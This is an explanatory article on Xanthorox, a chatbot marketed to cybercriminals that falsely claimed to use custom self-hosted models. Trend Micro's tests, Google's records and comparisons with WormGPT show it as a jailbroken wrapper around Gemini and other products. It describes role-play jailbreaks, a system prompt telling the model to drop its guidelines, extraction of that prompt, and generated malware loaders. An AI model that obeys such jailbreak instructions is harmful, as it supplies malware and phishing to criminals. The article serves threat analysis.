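# Xanthorox AI, a chatbot sold to cybercriminals

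## What was Xanthorox, and what did its seller claim?

Xanthorox AI was a paid chatbot that an anonymous developer marketed for cybercrime, such as writing malware or phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords or money. He promoted it on Telegram, Discord and dark-web forums, which can be reached only with special software. His main selling point, that he had built the AI himself and ran it on his own servers, was false. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the service was powered by several outside and commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026).

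The security company SlashNext described Xanthorox in April 2025. Trade publications repeated the description, often as fact, and the developer later used the publicity to sell subscriptions.

### Some terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes text or code in reply to a request. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and a few other companies make the most capable LLMs, and other firms build products on them. The general-purpose model underneath such a product is called its foundation model. As safeguards, the companies train their models to refuse requests for, say, ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), and they monitor accounts for misuse. A jailbreak is a way to get a model to answer requests that its safeguards should refuse. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes role-play, a common jailbreak in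 ChatGPT's early days. Users asked the chatbot to play a different AI that had no rules, and in character it wrote the phishing emails that it had otherwise refused to write.

A seller can package a jailbreak as a wrapper, which is software that passes a user's requests to someone else's model and presents the result as its own product. The wrapper usually reaches that model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. The customer sees a chatbot with a sinister name, but the model runs on the computers of an AI company, which can notice the traffic and close the account. A self-hosted model runs on computers the operator controls, so no AI company handles the requests.

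Self-hosting a model does not require building one. A person with strong enough hardware can download a free model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The developer of Xanthorox claimed that he ran the models on his servers and had also done the harder work of building them himself, rather than adapting someone else's. A buyer afraid of being caught had reason to care mainly about where the models ran.

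### When it appeared

Security firms disagree about when Xanthorox first appeared. S2W's *AI-powered Threats Case Study #03* (2025) says it first appeared on Telegram in July 2024, when the seller promoted it as a successor to WormGPT, a criminal chatbot from 2023. *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, by Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of the security company Trend Micro, dates the first announcement to October 2024, on the developer's private Telegram channel, and the first open advertising on dark-web forums to February 2025. SlashNext put the first sighting in "late Q1 2025".

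The February and late first-quarter dates are compatible, since a firm that watches forums may need a few weeks to notice a new advertisement. The July and October dates conflict because both concern Telegram. The developer may have mentioned his product elsewhere on the platform before he opened the private channel, but that is a guess. Either way, the service was at least five months old when SlashNext presented it as a new player, in a report that SiliconANGLE's *Xanthorox AI emerges as a new malicious threat in cybercrime communities* (2025) dates to 7 April.

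It is also unclear how widely criminals were discussing Xanthorox. SlashNext reported that it was circulating in cybercrime communities, and S2W reported that it was promoted on Telegram, dark-web forums and X, with trial access through Telegram bots and Discord. But Yael Kishon of the threat-intelligence company KELA told Scientific American that her firm had seen no chatter about it on other cybercrime forums and was not sure the tool was very active.

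### The advertised product

The fullest list of what the seller offered is in a SlashNext post by the company's researcher Daniel Kelley, which Security Boulevard's *Xanthorox AI* (2025) reprints in full.

| Part | What the seller advertised |
|---|---|
| Models | Five, each for a different kind of task, all custom-built, with no GPT, LLaMA or Claude (the models of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic) underneath |
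| Coder | Writes code and scripts, develops malware, exploits software vulnerabilities |
| Vision | Describes images and screenshots that the user uploads and extracts information from them |
| Reasoner Advanced | Imitates careful human reasoning |
| Voice | Holds live calls and exchanges voice messages |
| File analysis | Reads, summarises and rewrites files, including program code, plain text and PDFs |
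| Search | Gathers live results from more than 50 search engines |
| Hosting | Runs on the seller's own servers, beyond the data collection of other AI companies |
| Offline use | Works without a network connection |
| Modular design | Lets the operator update or replace single parts |

The figure of five models is hard to account for. Kelley's post names three. SC Media's *AI tool for cybercrime claims advanced capabilities without jailbreaks* adds a fourth, Xanthoroxv4, which in the screenshots looks like the general chatbot, with a voice module, a search button and an option to run code. eSecurity Planet's *Xanthorox AI* (2025) reaches five "language models" only by counting the voice and image modules as one and the web search tool as another.

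Offline use is hard to reconcile with live search. SC Media adopted the charitable reading that the service searches the web when it has a connection and answers from the model alone when it has none. But by the seller's own account, the models ran on the seller's servers, which a customer somewhere else can reach only over a network, so "local" in the advertising meant local to the seller. Offline use would have made sense if buyers received a copy of the models to run at home, but nothing in the advertised list offers them one. S2W nonetheless reported that the tool worked without internet connectivity, and noted on the next line that prospective customers could try it through Telegram and Discord.

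The privacy claim has a similar gap. A criminal may value keeping data away from OpenAI or Google, but the requests instead go to an anonymous man who sells to criminals. Sancho and colleagues remark that nobody can verify what he does with them. A live search across 50 engines would also send a customer's queries, in some form, to the companies that run those engines.

The developer contradicted his own promise that no outside model was involved. Scientific American found that he had admitted on his Telegram channel to using versions of Claude and of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, while he struggled with the limits of his hardware. Claude is one of the three names that the advertised list expressly rules out.

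Sancho and colleagues describe Agentex as part of the Xanthorox range, alongside the chatbot, though it does not appear in SlashNext's list. A customer describes what a malicious program should do, and Agentex is supposed to turn the description into a program that is ready to run.

### The seller

Kelley wrote of "developers" in the plural and of encrypted channels, but Scientific American found a lone entrepreneur who hid little apart from his name. He kept a page on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and a YouTube channel of screen recordings whose description said the content was just for fun. He posted about the project on Telegram to a little over 600 followers and took payment in cryptocurrency through a Discord server. Buyers could message him directly, without an introduction to a closed forum. *Xanthorox, the AI that promotes itself as an easy resource* (Xart, 2025) describes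 an official website with red letters on a black background and the slogan "the killer of WormGPT and EvilGPT".

Much of what the developer published was for show. In one recording, a user asks how to build a nuclear weapon in a basement, and the chatbot replies with the names of the fissile materials, which any textbook contains. Scientific American calls it an advertising stunt. The Telegram channel was full of racist and misogynist talk, and to show his followers how criminal the chatbot was, he once had it write instructions for a violent crime.

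The seller's account of Xanthorox's purpose kept changing. In March 2025 he told the channel that his work served "educational purposes". In April, after the press noticed him, he said that the attention frightened him and that the system was merely a "proof of concept". Soon afterwards he was boasting about the publicity, selling monthly access for $200 and posting screenshots of the payments. By the time Scientific American went to press, he had sold at least 13 subscriptions, raised the price to $300 and opened an online shop that promised customers a "secure, capable, and private Evil AI".

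Thirteen one-month subscriptions at those prices bring in between $2,600 and $3,900. This is a minimum, since some customers may have renewed and later sales may have been better. Still, it is very little compared with the cost of the computing power and expertise needed to train one competitive LLM, let alone five.

Sancho and colleagues found the monthly price still at $300, payable only in cryptocurrency, with an annual plan at $2,500. The annual plan cost less than twelve single months ($3,600) but added fine-tuning to the customer's wishes, early access to new features, direct contact with the developer and round-the-clock support.

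According to the same researchers, the developer now gave yet another account of Xanthorox's purpose, insisting that it was for ethical hacking, security research and penetration testing, in which a specialist attacks a system with its owner's consent to find its weak points. In his terms of service he wrote that he had restricted content that could unlawfully harm a company, and that the freedom he offered "does not extend to illicit activities". He threatened to close the account of anyone who used the service to make phishing sites or copies of bank websites. These statements are hard to reconcile with Agentex, or with a shop that sells an "Evil AI", and he most likely wanted legal cover. Customers could not be sure that he was bluffing about closing accounts, however, and the Trend Micro team took the threat seriously enough to leave phishing sites out of its tests.

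The operator's background is less clear. In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho repeat an investigative post's account that he set up Xanthorox after a failed partnership with one of the groups trading on the WormGPT name, but they do not vouch for it.

### SlashNext's report and the press

SlashNext sold protection against phishing emails, so it had a commercial interest in publishing an alarming report, though that does not make the report wrong. Kelley's post ends with a sales pitch for the company's products.

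Kelley's post attributes some claims to the seller and states others as fact. He wrote that Xanthorox, unlike its predecessors, "doesn't rely on jailbreaks or tweaks to existing foundation models", but used "the developers claim" in the next sentence, about the self-contained system and private servers. He introduced the five models with "according to the seller" and labeled the feature list as claims. In the closing pitch, he wrote without attribution that Xanthorox "is" a self-hosted system that works without commercial AI models.

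Where Kelley did weigh the claims, he asked whether they were technically possible. He argued that customisable models and ways of adding voice and images already exist, and that the claim about collecting search results "seems believable" because the practice is common. Even if Xanthorox fell short, he added, someone could build a system like it. Most of this is right, but a wrapper could have offered the same features, so it doesn't show whether the seller was running one, as earlier sellers had and as a sceptical reader would have suspected first. Finding out required using the service and questioning it. SlashNext's field chief technology officer, Stephen Kowski, told SC Media that the team had obtained its screenshots and observed some of the capabilities through videos the developer had posted, so its evidence was the seller's own promotional material.

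SC Media handled this better than most. Its article says that the tool "purports" to offer five models, attributes the custom-built claim to the developer, and makes the advantage over wrappers conditional on the claims being true. Others were less careful:

- SiliconANGLE kept "its developers claim" for the private infrastructure, but reported in its own voice that Xanthorox had abandoned existing foundation models altogether.
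- Hackread's *Xanthorox AI Surfaces on Dark Web as Full Spectrum Hacking Assistant*, whose author had the report before publication, wrote that the service was "reportedly" circulating among criminals and then that it "is a fully custom-built platform".
- Infosecurity Magazine's *Darknet’s Xanthorox AI Offers Customizable Tools for Hackers* dropped the attribution and described the system as "built entirely on private servers".
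- eSecurity Planet told readers outright that Xanthorox was not based on existing AI platforms.

Like the trade press, the threat-intelligence firm S2W stated in May that the tool ran a proprietary model on the seller's private server.

These articles rested on one report, so they were not independent confirmation. Four of them (SC Media, SiliconANGLE, Hackread and Infosecurity Magazine) also carried much the same remarks by one outside expert, Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd. In the version he emailed to SiliconANGLE, Ellis praised the local training that the developers "seem to have used", though nobody outside the project had examined the design.

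Later accounts also added details. Kelley had written of automated attacks, never autonomous ones. AI Incident Database's *Xanthorox AI* (2025) is a copy of his text in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, but its incident title includes the phrase "Autonomous Cyberattack Platform". eSecurity Planet and Enterprise Security Tech's *Xanthorox AI* both quote an anonymous seller, in identical words, boasting that he built everything from the ground up. The quote does not appear in SlashNext's post, and neither outlet identifies the forum where he supposedly wrote it, so it is not evidence of what he said.

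According to Scientific American, the developer's new shop referred to Kelley's post much as another shop would display a product endorsement. The post came from a security company, but its description of the product was based on the developer's own videos.

Varonis, a data-security company, announced its purchase of SlashNext on 2 September 2025 (Varonis, 2025) and now carries SlashNext's post on its own site, dated 3 October 2025. The new version, Varonis' *Xanthorox AI* (2025), contains no correction and no mention of the developer's admission about Claude and DeepSeek, but some of its wording has changed. Kelley wrote that Xanthorox "presents itself as" a comprehensive hacking tool, which is now "is", and that the service could "reportedly" gather information from over 50 search engines, which now appears without "reportedly". The claim that Reasoner Advanced "could very well support"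 persuasive writing was instead softened to "could support". The sentence denying any reliance on jailbreaks or existing models remains, and the closing pitch now names Varonis as the company that will stop the threat.

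## What could it do when researchers tested it?

SlashNext, quoted by Hackread, concluded from the developer's videos that Xanthorox "hits most of the marks needed for a versatile hacking assistant". In the spring of 2025, Scientific American found no data on how well it worked apart from the seller's claims and recordings. Sancho and colleagues at Trend Micro later used the service themselves. They got the chatbot to produce working malicious code but could not get it to search the web, and they did not test several advertised features.

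### How the researchers tested it

Trend Micro's post has no date, but the web address of its Japanese edition, *サイバー犯罪者に注目されるLLMサービス「Xanthorox」の実態を分析*, points to November 2025. The post lists the $300 monthly price that the developer introduced that spring, so the researchers probably ran the test between then and November.

The team asked for malicious code, information and role-play of the kind an ordinary cybercriminal would want. They then used both manual questions and AI Scanner, a Trend Micro product not yet on sale, to ask the chatbot how it was built. They judged the answers themselves and published no score and no count of requests or failures. They did not report trying the same requests on an ordinary chatbot.

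The lack of a comparison with commercial chatbots matters because the researchers state that those chatbots refuse any attempt to obtain malicious code. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a counterexample from September 2025, a malicious program called HONESTCUE that sent requests to Gemini and received code for downloading further malware. Google's analysts thought the request would probably look harmless to anyone who did not know where it came from. Mainstream models will therefore write some components of malware when nothing in the request reveals the purpose. A side-by-side test would have shown how much more Xanthorox gave its paying customers than a mainstream chatbot would have.

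### Malicious code

Sancho and colleagues asked the chatbot to write two programs. One was a loader, which starts other, hidden code, in this case in a way that security software would find hard to notice. The other was an obfuscator, which scrambles the names and text in a program so that people and scanners struggle to read it. The chatbot produced both as requested, with clear comments and setup instructions. The researchers thought the loader was good enough to use as it was or to build on. Trend Micro adds in the Japanese edition that the loader ran as expected, but neither edition reports a test against antivirus software.

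Xart found the seller's website advertising AI-generated ransomware that "bypasses all antiviruses". Jordi Serra, a security expert she interviewed, explained that sites like this let people generate different versions of a program in the hope that one gets through. But antivirus software looks for specific behaviour, so a new version that behaves the same way may still trigger it, even if its code is different. Sancho and colleagues report no ransomware test, so the seller's claim remains unverified.

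The people typing the requests were also specialists. They told the chatbot in technical terms which methods the loader should use and which it should avoid, details a beginner would not have known to ask for. The test therefore shows that Xanthorox could carry out an expert's specification, but it is weaker evidence for one of the researchers' main claims, that such tools make it easier to get into cybercrime. The comments and set-up instructions would presumably help a beginner, but the team did not test the chatbot with one.

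### Information

Xanthorox did badly as a source of information, mainly because it had no internet access. The interface had an option to turn it on, but Sancho and colleagues got only an error message when they tried. They could not get current facts about a company or person, which an attacker needs for reconnaissance, or a summary of discussions on criminal forums, even those open to anyone on the dark web. Xanthorox also had no information about fairly recent software vulnerabilities and did not help plan attacks that relied on them.

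An operator can keep a model's answers current without web access by attaching a database and passing relevant extracts to the model with each question. Xanthorox's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user types anything, defined a tool for retrieving knowledge, but the researchers found no sign of a database behind it. They asked the chatbot directly and tried to make it repeat any text in the conversation that the user had not typed. A chatbot's answers about its own construction are poor evidence, but Xanthorox also lacked information about recent vulnerabilities, which suggests that it had no such database.

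The researchers suspect that the developer left browsing out on purpose. He was sending requests to another company's model, and visits to criminal sites could have exposed him. He may also just never have connected a search engine. Google's analysts, quoted by Tom's Hardware, found LibreChat and Open WebUI in the service, both of which are free, ready-made chat interfaces. Such interfaces can display a search button even when search isn't connected.

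The chatbot had no stolen card numbers or leaked passwords to provide. When the researchers asked about logs from LummaStealer and RedLine, two programs criminals use to steal saved passwords and other data, it offered to write code to sort through them. The researchers do not report checking that code.

### Results by feature

The table sets the main features that the seller advertised or the press described beside the results from Sancho and colleagues.

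| Feature | Result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malicious code | Worked | Clear, usable code for two tasks |
| Live web search | Failed | The option returned an error |
| Help with software vulnerabilities | Failed | No information on fairly recent ones |
| Ransomware that evades antivirus | Not tested | |
| Phishing sites | Not tested | The seller threatened to close accounts |
| Agentex | Not tested | Seen only in a demonstration video |
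| Voice | Not tested | |
| Image analysis | Not tested | |
| File analysis | Not tested | |
| Reasoner Advanced | Not tested | |
| Offline use | Not tested | The team used a web application |

No one appears to have independently tested Xanthorox's voice, image or file features, or the deepfakes (fake video or audio of real people) that Scientific American says it generates. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd told the magazine that the tool appeared to contain expert systems that checked one another's work, which earlier criminal AI had lacked. He acknowledged that many details were unknown, and Trend Micro's test did not show whether he was right.

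Sancho and colleagues wrote that they knew Xanthorox could create phishing sites, but they gave no evidence. They are probably right, since a chatbot that can write a working loader can very likely write a web page that imitates a bank's. The seller's ban covered fake sites, and the team reported no test of phishing emails either. That is a notable gap, because emails are easier to produce and obviously useful to criminals. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the underground market, lists drafting phishing messages first among the routine jobs that criminals speed up with AI.

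The researchers tried role-play only briefly. Xanthorox played a flirtatious woman with a dark sense of humour who would discuss violence or sex without restriction. The researchers often found the character annoying and could not see how it helped anyone commit a crime, though they thought it might attract customers with no criminal purpose.

### Agentex

An ordinary chatbot returns code as text, which the customer has to turn into a working program. Agentex was supposed to do this automatically. If it worked, it would be the most valuable product in the range for a buyer who could not program.

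Sancho and colleagues could not test Agentex. Judging from the demonstration video, they thought it ran on the customer's own computer and sent requests through an API to Xanthorox's model, which wrote the code without safeguards. They contrasted Agentex with Cline and Claude Code, two legitimate coding agents (programs that use a model to write and run code) with built-in protections against malicious requests. If they read the video correctly, Agentex would have stopped working whenever the developer lost access to the model.

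A seller can record a demonstration as many times as he likes and publish the one that worked. Ciancaglini and Sancho explain why the failures matter when they discuss a different kind of malware, which requests new code from a model after infecting a computer. They write that if a hundred infected machines request the same function, some will receive code that behaves differently and some will receive code that does not compile into a working program. An Agentex customer would get the same variation, but he could try again before attacking anyone.

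### How much the results prove

The version of Xanthorox that Trend Micro tested could help with programming, but it could not look up a potential victim. A loader only starts malicious code that the attacker already has. The attacker must still choose a victim, get the program onto the victim's computer, avoid detection and find a way to profit.

Sancho and colleagues called Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming" but still considered it useful to criminals for writing malicious code and for introducing them to subjects that ordinary chatbots restrict. They thought whether it was worth the monthly fee depended on how much a buyer valued the promised privacy. They opened their post with more alarming warnings about system compromise and data theft, and said that tools like this could affect any industry that relies on technology. In their analysis, the researchers mention a filter that Trend Micro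 sells to AI providers to detect malicious requests and answers. The company gains when people worry about services like Xanthorox, so the lukewarm verdict is easier to trust than the warnings.

The team's verdict applies only to the version it tested. The developer posted regular updates, and his annual plan promised fine-tuning to the customer's wishes, which the team did not report testing. In February 2026, Google's analysts, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, described "an agentic AI service", meaning one that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The developer had built it using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting a model to outside tools and data.

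One of the tools was Hexstrike AI, which is made for security testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT31, a Chinese government-backed hacking group, experimented with Hexstrike while using Gemini to look for weaknesses in specific American targets. With working tools of this kind, Xanthorox could do considerably more than the chatbot Trend Micro tried, but no published test shows whether the developer got them to work.

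Later versions could also be worse, because the service may have lost the model it ran on since the researchers tested it. Google told Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using its models in violation of its rules, and says it disables the accounts and projects of people who do this.

### Other tests and real attacks

No other security firm appears to have published a hands-on test. Trend Micro's follow-up by Ciancaglini and Sancho, released on 28 January 2026, draws on the earlier analysis for its account of Xanthorox. Rapid7 reproduced the service's website and price list in June 2026 but did not report testing it. It recommended treating Xanthorox as an "ambitiously marketed platform" rather than a proven leader of the underground market.

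No public report traces a real attack to Xanthorox either. This fits with the developer's few known sales and with KELA finding no discussion of it on other criminal forums. But the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has used the tool in an attack, because code copied from a chat window does not normally show which chatbot wrote it.

Investigators have an easier time when malware itself contacts or downloads a model. Ciancaglini and Sancho list five such programs, one of which matches a university team's demonstration. None of the five used Xanthorox; they relied on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or the public repository Hugging Face.

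An AI company can sometimes use its own records to link a user's requests to a later attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw an unidentified group use Gemini to search for email addresses and account credentials, then shortly afterwards target the same accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This would be harder with Xanthorox. If the developer passed his customers' requests through his own accounts, Google would have seen many customers as a single user.

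## Whose AI models was it running on?

Evidence that Xanthorox relied on other companies' models came from the developer, the chatbot itself and, most convincingly, Google. There is no public evidence that the developer built a model.

### The developer's admission

The earliest evidence is the seller's admission on Telegram, found by Scientific American, that he used Claude and DeepSeek. It carries some weight because he was selling the product as one that contained no outside model and had nothing to gain by saying otherwise. But the magazine did not report which versions he used or for which features, and he could have used Claude only to help write his own software.

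DeepSeek releases models that anyone can download, so the developer could have run one on a strong enough computer and truthfully called it self-hosted, though not custom-built. His complaints about hardware would fit that. Anthropic does not offer Claude for download, so its users have to send requests to Anthropic or to a cloud company that resells access. If Claude answered any customers, the claim about private servers was false for those answers. Scientific American printed no reply from Anthropic or DeepSeek, and Google's account of Xanthorox mentions neither, so this part of the story rests on the developer's word.

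### The system prompt and the persona

Sancho and colleagues asked the chatbot for its system prompt, and it printed the text without resistance. The prompt's main instruction was to disregard guidelines and moral limits, and the developer had apparently not told the chatbot to keep the prompt secret. Chatbots can invent system prompts, but the researchers trusted this one because the same text came back on repeated attempts, whereas invented text would probably have varied more. It also sometimes appeared unasked while they were trying to change the chatbot's personality.

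Besides the jailbreak, the prompt defined a role-play tool and set up the flirtatious character that the team had found annoying. The jailbreak is evidence that the seller had not trained his own model for crime, because such a model would have had no refusals to remove.

This argument is stronger against the "custom-built" claim than the "self-hosted" one, because many downloadable models also refuse criminal requests, and someone running one at home might write a similar prompt. But the researchers point out that public repositories such as Hugging Face and ModelScope offer plenty of free models without those restrictions. A seller who could host one of them had little reason to use a jailbreak.

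The team also asked the chatbot to summarise the data used for its fine-tuning. It consistently described material meant to remove inhibitions and reinforce the character. These answers are weaker evidence than the system prompt, because a model cannot open its own training files. The system prompt is included in every conversation, so the chatbot may have been paraphrasing it, and the developer may not have fine-tuned anything.

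Either way, the researchers found no sign of extra training in hacking. They concluded that Xanthorox was only as capable as the model it ran on. The competent code in their test therefore most likely came from a general-purpose model that no longer refused harmful requests.

### The chatbot's account of itself

When the researchers asked the chatbot which foundation model it used, it repeatedly named Gemini Pro. They note that Google runs Gemini only on its own infrastructure and releases its downloadable models under a different name, Gemma. If the chatbot's answer was right, the central model was not running on the seller's servers.

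A model's statements about itself are weak evidence, however, because it cannot inspect the computer it runs on. It generates its own name like any other text, from patterns in its training data and from its instructions, where an operator can put any name. A model trained on many conversations with another company's chatbot may give that chatbot's name, and a downloaded copy of Gemma might call itself Gemini. Repeating the question does not help much, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Still, the developer had good reason to hide Google's name and no obvious reason to plant it, so the answer was a useful lead. The researchers acknowledged that the developer might switch the service between several models as it suited him.

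They had weaker evidence for which version it was. The chatbot reported that its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, was 72,000 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, about four characters in Gemini. From this they inferred that Xanthorox must be based on Gemini Pro 1.0, but that does not match Google's published limits.

| Model | Published limit, in tokens | Retirement of the last stable version |
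|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32,000 | 21 April 2025 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million at first, later 2,097,152 | 24 September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,048,576 | Planned for 17 June 2026 |

Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) gives the limit for the first generation. Google's *What is a long context window?* gives the same figure and the first limit for 1.5 Pro. The later limits come from Google's 2024 list *Model variants* and Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*. The retirement dates come from Google Cloud's *Model versions* and apply to Vertex AI, the company's platform for business customers.

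A window of 72,000 tokens is more than twice what Gemini 1.0 Pro could handle. The dates are also a problem. The price that Sancho and colleagues saw puts their test in the spring of 2025 or later. Google had probably retired 1.0 Pro from Vertex AI by then, and requests to a retired model fail. The model was due to end even earlier on AI Studio, Google's simpler website for developers. Google had announced two conflicting end dates there, 15 February and 9 April 2025, according to TechIssuesToday's *Google warns AI Studio users about discontinuing Gemini 1.0 Pro in February* (2024).

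The 2024 list favours the researchers' guess in one respect, because it shows that 1.0 Pro supported fine-tuning and 1.5 Pro did not. But it also shows that 1.0 Pro did not support system instructions, which Xanthorox plainly used in some form, and the evidence for fine-tuning was already weak.

A newer Gemini model seems more likely. The developer could have capped conversation length to save money, since providers usually charge by the token, or the chatbot could have generated a false number. Neither explanation identifies the version. The mistake barely weakens the team's broader finding, because Google was able to check that independently.

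### Google's records

Google investigated and confirmed to Trend Micro that Xanthorox had been using its models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the service used several commercial products. It also named four open-source tools, made by other people, that Xanthorox's developer had connected to those products through MCP: the chat interfaces LibreChat-AI and Open WebUI, the security-testing tool Hexstrike AI and the coding assistant Crush.

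A provider's account records are better evidence than a chatbot's output or its seller's claims. Each request to Gemini's API carries a key, a secret string of characters that belongs to a particular account, so Google can see which account sent the request, when it arrived and which model processed it. Investigators with a subscription to Xanthorox could also type an unusual phrase into the chatbot and look for it in Google's logs, though Google has not said whether it did this. A company also has little reason to claim falsely that a criminal service was running on its product.

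Google's records cannot show what the developer sent to Anthropic or anyone else, so the statement that he used several outside products must rest partly on other evidence, which Google did not describe. The finding about Gemini is better supported.

Google's report does not give the version of Gemini, the number of accounts or requests, the dates of use, the names of the other commercial products or the method that linked the accounts to Xanthorox. Google offered registered users a free collection of technical indicators for the activity in the report. The report also does not show whether Gemini handled nearly every request or only some. If the developer sent different kinds of request to different companies, that might explain why he advertised five models, but this is speculation.

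### The path of one request

Google published no diagram of the service. The parts it named, together with Trend Micro's observations, suggest roughly this route:

1. A customer types a request into the Xanthorox web page, which may well have run on the seller's own server.
2. The seller's software adds the system prompt and the earlier conversation, and attaches an API key.
3. The whole package travels over the internet to Google or another provider, which checks the key, runs the model on its own computers and charges the account.
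4. If the model needs an outside tool, it sends back an instruction to use one. The seller's software runs the tool through MCP and returns the result to the model.
5. The finished answer goes back to the seller's server, which displays it under the Xanthorox name.

The fourth step applies to the version that Google described. Trend Micro did not report any working tools in the one it tested.

According to Scientific American, early wrappers for ChatGPT reworded each request to trick the model into answering. Xanthorox seems to have relied mainly on its standing instructions instead.

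### Privacy, offline use and shutdown

On this route, at least two parties could read what a customer typed. The seller promised in his terms of service that Xanthorox did not store or share data, but the service could not work unless his software passed requests to another company. The seller's account gave customers some cover, but a request can identify its author or the intended victim, and Google says it works with law enforcement when appropriate. The seller could also connect the same text to a Discord account and a cryptocurrency payment.

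The claim that Xanthorox can run offline, which SiliconANGLE repeated, is also false, because a service that depends on Gemini stops working when it loses its connection to Google.

It is less clear whether a wrapper or a self-hosted model is harder to shut down. Google could cut off a wrapper's access to its models by disabling an account, without finding the developer or his server. But a seller with accounts at several companies can then switch his software to a different model, and his customers may notice only that the answers have changed. To stop a self-hosted model, someone would have to find the machine or persuade the firm that houses it to act.

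### Why sellers rent models anyway

Sancho and colleagues call Xanthorox a prime example of the difficulties of jailbreak-as-a-service, the sale of access to a commercial model whose safeguards the seller has bypassed. The seller supplies the accounts, the jailbreak and a convenient web page, so the buyer does not have to find a jailbreak that still works or risk his own account. In *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*, Greig quotes Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace, who warned that because of this emerging market, attackers would not need the technical skill to develop such tools themselves.

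One reason to rent a model is quality. Sancho and colleagues judged that locally hosted models still could not match those of the major providers, and Google's analysts found that criminals struggle to develop custom models. Renting also suits a man who has sold a dozen or so subscriptions, because an API bill rises and falls with use, while a powerful server costs much the same however many customers use it. SecurityBrief Asia's *AI crime matures as jailbreak, malware & deepfakes grow* (2026) reports Trend Micro's finding that criminal groups had become less interested in experiments and more interested in reliability and lower costs. Renting serves both aims as long as the provider doesn't notice the misuse.

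The drawback is that the seller has to restrain his own customers. Sancho and colleagues argue that the more detailed a malicious request is, the more likely the provider is to flag it. The developer's ban on phishing sites gave him legal cover, but he may also have meant it to protect the accounts his business depended on.

Other criminal AI services seem to have made the same choice. Rapid7 found in June 2026 that most did not appear to use original models, and that many were wrappers or adapted versions of models that anyone can download. The false advertising has also continued. In August 2026, Todd reported in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that ThreatDown had found Kriminal, a chatbot openly marketed to cybercriminals, was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok.

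### Stolen keys

Anyone who runs such a service at scale needs a supply of API keys, and some criminals steal them. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a black market in stolen keys, where the original owners pay for the buyers' use. Attackers regularly exploit default passwords and other well-known weaknesses to collect keys from One API and New API, two platforms popular with people in countries that restrict access to AI services.

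Rapid7 adds that a stolen key lets a criminal get around restrictions tied to his own identity and use more capable models than he could otherwise reach. Stolen accounts may also expose the owner's conversations, source code or customer data. Rapid7 advises companies to guard AI accounts and access tokens as carefully as their cloud passwords.

Neither Google nor Trend Micro reports that Xanthorox's developer used stolen keys, although Google discusses the trade in them directly after Xanthorox. He could have opened the accounts himself and paid the bills.

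### After Google disabled the accounts

Google reported that it had disabled "all identified accounts and AI Studio projects" associated with Xanthorox, but it did not say when. Developers use these projects to manage their API keys and usage. Google could act only against accounts it had found, and it had no power over accounts at other AI companies. The developer could also have tried to open new accounts.

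Google said the activity was "successfully mitigated" but did not claim that Xanthorox had closed. Rapid7's June 2026 survey includes undated pictures of Xanthorox's website and price list, which do not show whether the service was still taking customers. There appears to be no public account of whether the developer gave up, moved to other models or kept selling subscriptions.

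## How did it compare with WormGPT and similar tools?

Xanthorox cost more than its best-known rivals and, on the few figures available, had far fewer paying customers than the original WormGPT of 2023. It probably ran on a much more capable model, but that model belonged to Google, whereas WormGPT's creator said he used a free one that anyone can download. WormGPT therefore probably came closer to the independence that Xanthorox's seller advertised.

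### The original WormGPT

WormGPT started on Hack Forums, an English-language forum with a busy trade in hacking tools. According to Simonovich's 2025 report for the security company Cato Networks, *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, a user called "Last" announced it in March 2023 and released it in June. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts the launch in July, the same month SlashNext tested the tool.

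The creator said he had fine-tuned GPT-J, a 2021 model from the research group EleutherAI, on malware-related data. GPT-J was small even by 2023 standards, with six billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs identified "Last" as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old programmer from Porto. Morais told Krebs on Security (2023) that roughly 200 customers had paid and that other coders did about two-thirds of the work. WormGPT closed the same day, and its developers blamed the publicity.

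Morais had already begun to back away from his advertising, much as Xanthorox's developer would two years later. He had launched WormGPT as a way to do "all sorts of illegal stuff", and in late July he was still assuring a forum member that malware written with it would get past most antivirus programs. By August he wanted people to see WormGPT as uncensored rather than criminal, and said he had blocked requests about ransomware and financial crime.

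*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the first systematic study of criminal AI services, put WormGPT's revenue at more than $28,000 in two months. Divided among 200 customers, that is about $140 each, or roughly one or two months' subscription. The total is at least seven times what Xanthorox's 13 known subscriptions would have brought in.

The evidence that WormGPT used GPT-J is mostly Morais's word, and he declined to tell Krebs where his models came from. Lin and colleagues could not check because they paid for WormGPT but never received access, and forum users reported the same experience. Still, GPT-J was an unimpressive model to admit using, and Morais conceded that WormGPT was no different from other uncensored AI, or even a jailbroken ChatGPT. No one has published evidence that the original WormGPT depended on an AI company's servers.

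WormGPT's independence did not make it good. ITPro's *What is hackbot as a service and are malicious LLMs a risk?* quotes a reviewer who dismissed it as "just an old cheap version of ChatGPT" and found it just as restrictive. The reviewer may have run into restrictions that Morais added, or may have bought one of the many copies.

### A name anyone could use

Sellers kept using the WormGPT name after the original product ended. Simonovich gained access to two later chatbots offered under that name on BreachForums, another criminal forum. A user called "xzin0vich" advertised the first in October 2024, and one called "keanu" advertised the second in February 2025, the month Xanthorox's developer began advertising openly on forums.

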